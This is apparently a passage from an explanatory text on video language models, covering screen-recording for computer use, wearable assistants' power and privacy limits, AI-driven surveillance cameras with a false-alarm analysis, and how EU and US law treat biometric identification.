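Computer work avoids part of this problem because the possible actions are simple and the screen shows their effects. In 2022, OpenAI demonstrated a way to use such recordings with Video PreTraining, a Minecraft project. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play together with their key presses and mouse movements. One model learned from these recordings to infer the players' actions from the pictures, then labelled about 70,000 hours of ordinary online video with the actions it inferred. A second model learned to play from the labelled video. After further training by trial and error, it could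 make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes.

Following an office worker's screen needs high resolution but few pictures. At 1,120 tokens per picture, one picture per second comes to about 4 million tokens an hour. If the worker clicks 600 times in that hour and the software takes one picture per click, the total is 672,000 tokens, a sixth as many. Taking pictures only at clicks would miss changes that happen between them, such as an error message that appears and vanishes.

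The model's input may also include passwords, medical records and private messages. Microsoft had this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen every few seconds so that users can search them later. It postponed the release in 2024 after security researchers criticised how Recall stored the pictures. An employer who wants to record procedures could limit recording to one program and agreed hours.

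### Assistants in phones and glasses

Current systems come close to meeting the requirements for answering a wearer's questions. One picture per second is enough to answer "Which of these is the coriander?", and the delay budget in "Calculating memory and delay for a continuous stream" came to about one second. Warnings are much harder, because they have to come within about half a second and even the best live model in the DIVE test often missed the right moment.

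Power limits both uses. An AGX Thor at its full 130 watts would empty a 0.6 watt-hour glasses battery in 17 seconds, so a model of that size has to run somewhere else. Even sending the video takes a lot of power. When Meta introduced live video conversations on its Ray-Ban glasses in December 2024, a full charge allowed about half an hour of conversation. If the battery held 0.6 watt-hours, the glasses would draw an average of 1.2 watts, nearly all of which turns into heat beside the wearer's head.

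A small detector that wakes the camera link only when needed would extend battery life the most. If the link ran for 5 per cent of the time and the detector used 0.05 watts, together they would average 0.11 watts and the battery would last about five and a half hours. As in any cascade, the assistant would miss whatever the detector missed. A phone's battery is about 25 times as large, but the owner has to hold the phone up or wear it on a strap.

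The connection is less of a limit than the battery. Sending one 100-kilobyte picture per second uses 360 megabytes an hour, which a good mobile network can carry easily. But in a cellar or a crowded station, the pictures may arrive late or not at all. A blind person shouldn't depend on such a system to cross a road unless it can give warnings without a connection.

People near someone wearing camera glasses haven't agreed to be filmed. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face-search website and showed that they could find the names of strangers on the street. Most makers fit a small light that shows when the camera is on, but passers-by may not notice it or know what it means, and it doesn't show where the pictures go.

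In Europe, data protection law can apply to a camera even when it's used privately. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that filming a public footpath with a home security camera wasn't a purely personal activity. The same reasoning could apply to glasses that film continuously in the street, though the court didn't decide that. An assistant that processes each picture and deletes it at once would reduce the risk to bystanders, but it couldn't answer questions about earlier pictures, such as where the user left their keys.

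### Cameras that no longer need a watcher

Security cameras record far more than people can watch, so most footage goes unseen unless someone reports a crime. Older software could detect particular events, but a developer had to train a detector for each one. With a video language model, an operator can type "Has anyone fallen on the stairs?" one day and "Who stopped to read the protest poster?" the next, without new software, training or staff.

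A model can also make past events searchable by describing them in text. If it writes 100 tokens about each ten-second clip, it produces 864,000 tokens per camera per day. A year of these descriptions takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with nearly 16,000 gigabytes for the video at 4 megabits per second. An operator who deletes the video after 30 days, as a local rule may require, could still keep a searchable record of who came and went, unless the rule also covers text.

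Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned of this change in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019). The number of people available to watch had long limited how closely anyone could monitor the public, and software removes that limit. Cost still limits the largest schemes, as the estimate for a billion cameras in "Projecting cost, capacity and ability" showed, but it wouldn't stop a city with 1,000 cameras, which would pay about $530,000 a year at 6 cents per camera-hour.

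However, the city would have trouble with false alarms. Suppose the system checks every camera for a violent attack every ten seconds, for a total of 8.64 million checks a day. Suppose also that ten real attacks happen each day, each visible in one clip, and that the model detects nine of them. A person needs 30 seconds to review each alarm.

| False alarms per check | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time per day |
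|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 86,400 | 0.01% | 720 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,640 | 0.1% | 72 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 864 | 1% | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 51% | 9 minutes |

A model that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless clips would still raise enough alarms to keep nine people busy for a full working day, and they would find one real attack in about every 960 alarms. Attacks are so rare that even this low error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms in a row are also likely to start dismissing real attacks.

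Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce errors less than multiplying the error rates suggests, because a model that mistakes two people hugging for a fight will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later. Having a different, larger model review each alarm should help more. But it would make mistakes too, as the police body-camera study suggests, and would dismiss some real attacks before a person saw them.

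France tested a simpler kind of automatic monitoring around the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law allowed software to look for eight kinds of event, such as abandoned objects, fires and people who had fallen, and prohibited facial recognition. The official evaluation committee found that results varied widely with the task and the position of the cameras. At sites of the railway company SNCF, the software raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects. The committee judged 62 per cent of them false and only 21, about one in 13, relevant.

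Matching faces against a list can produce far fewer false alarms. London's Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. They reported about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false, or roughly one per 300,000 faces scanned. The task is much narrower than recognising a fight, and officers choose the place and set up the cameras for it. The count of false alarms doesn't include wanted people the system failed to recognise.

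### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with a few exceptions. The term covers systems that compare people's faces, or other bodily features such as the way they walk, with a database as they pass. Police may use these systems to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must have a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

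This prohibition on real-time identification has applied since 2 February 2025. Identifying people later from recorded footage is allowed but counts as high-risk, and the rules for such high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, but not the prohibition. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which date applies.

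Much of what a video language model can do falls outside these rules on identification. A system that reports a fallen passenger doesn't identify anyone. One that follows "the man in the red coat" from camera to camera uses his clothes rather than a bodily feature, though it may let police find him almost as easily. Data protection law still applies to such tracking, because the operator could identify the man. That law requires a legal basis and a justified purpose, but it doesn't contain the AI Act's list of permitted searches. The Act also bans software that infers the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons. A restaurant in the EU could therefore use its kitchen camera to check for smoke, but not to judge from a cook's face whether the cook is unhappy.

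The United States has no comparable federal law. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and some cities restrict police use of facial recognition. Rules about faces leave the same gap as in Europe, because an operator can ask a model about clothes, cars, companions and habits without running a face search.
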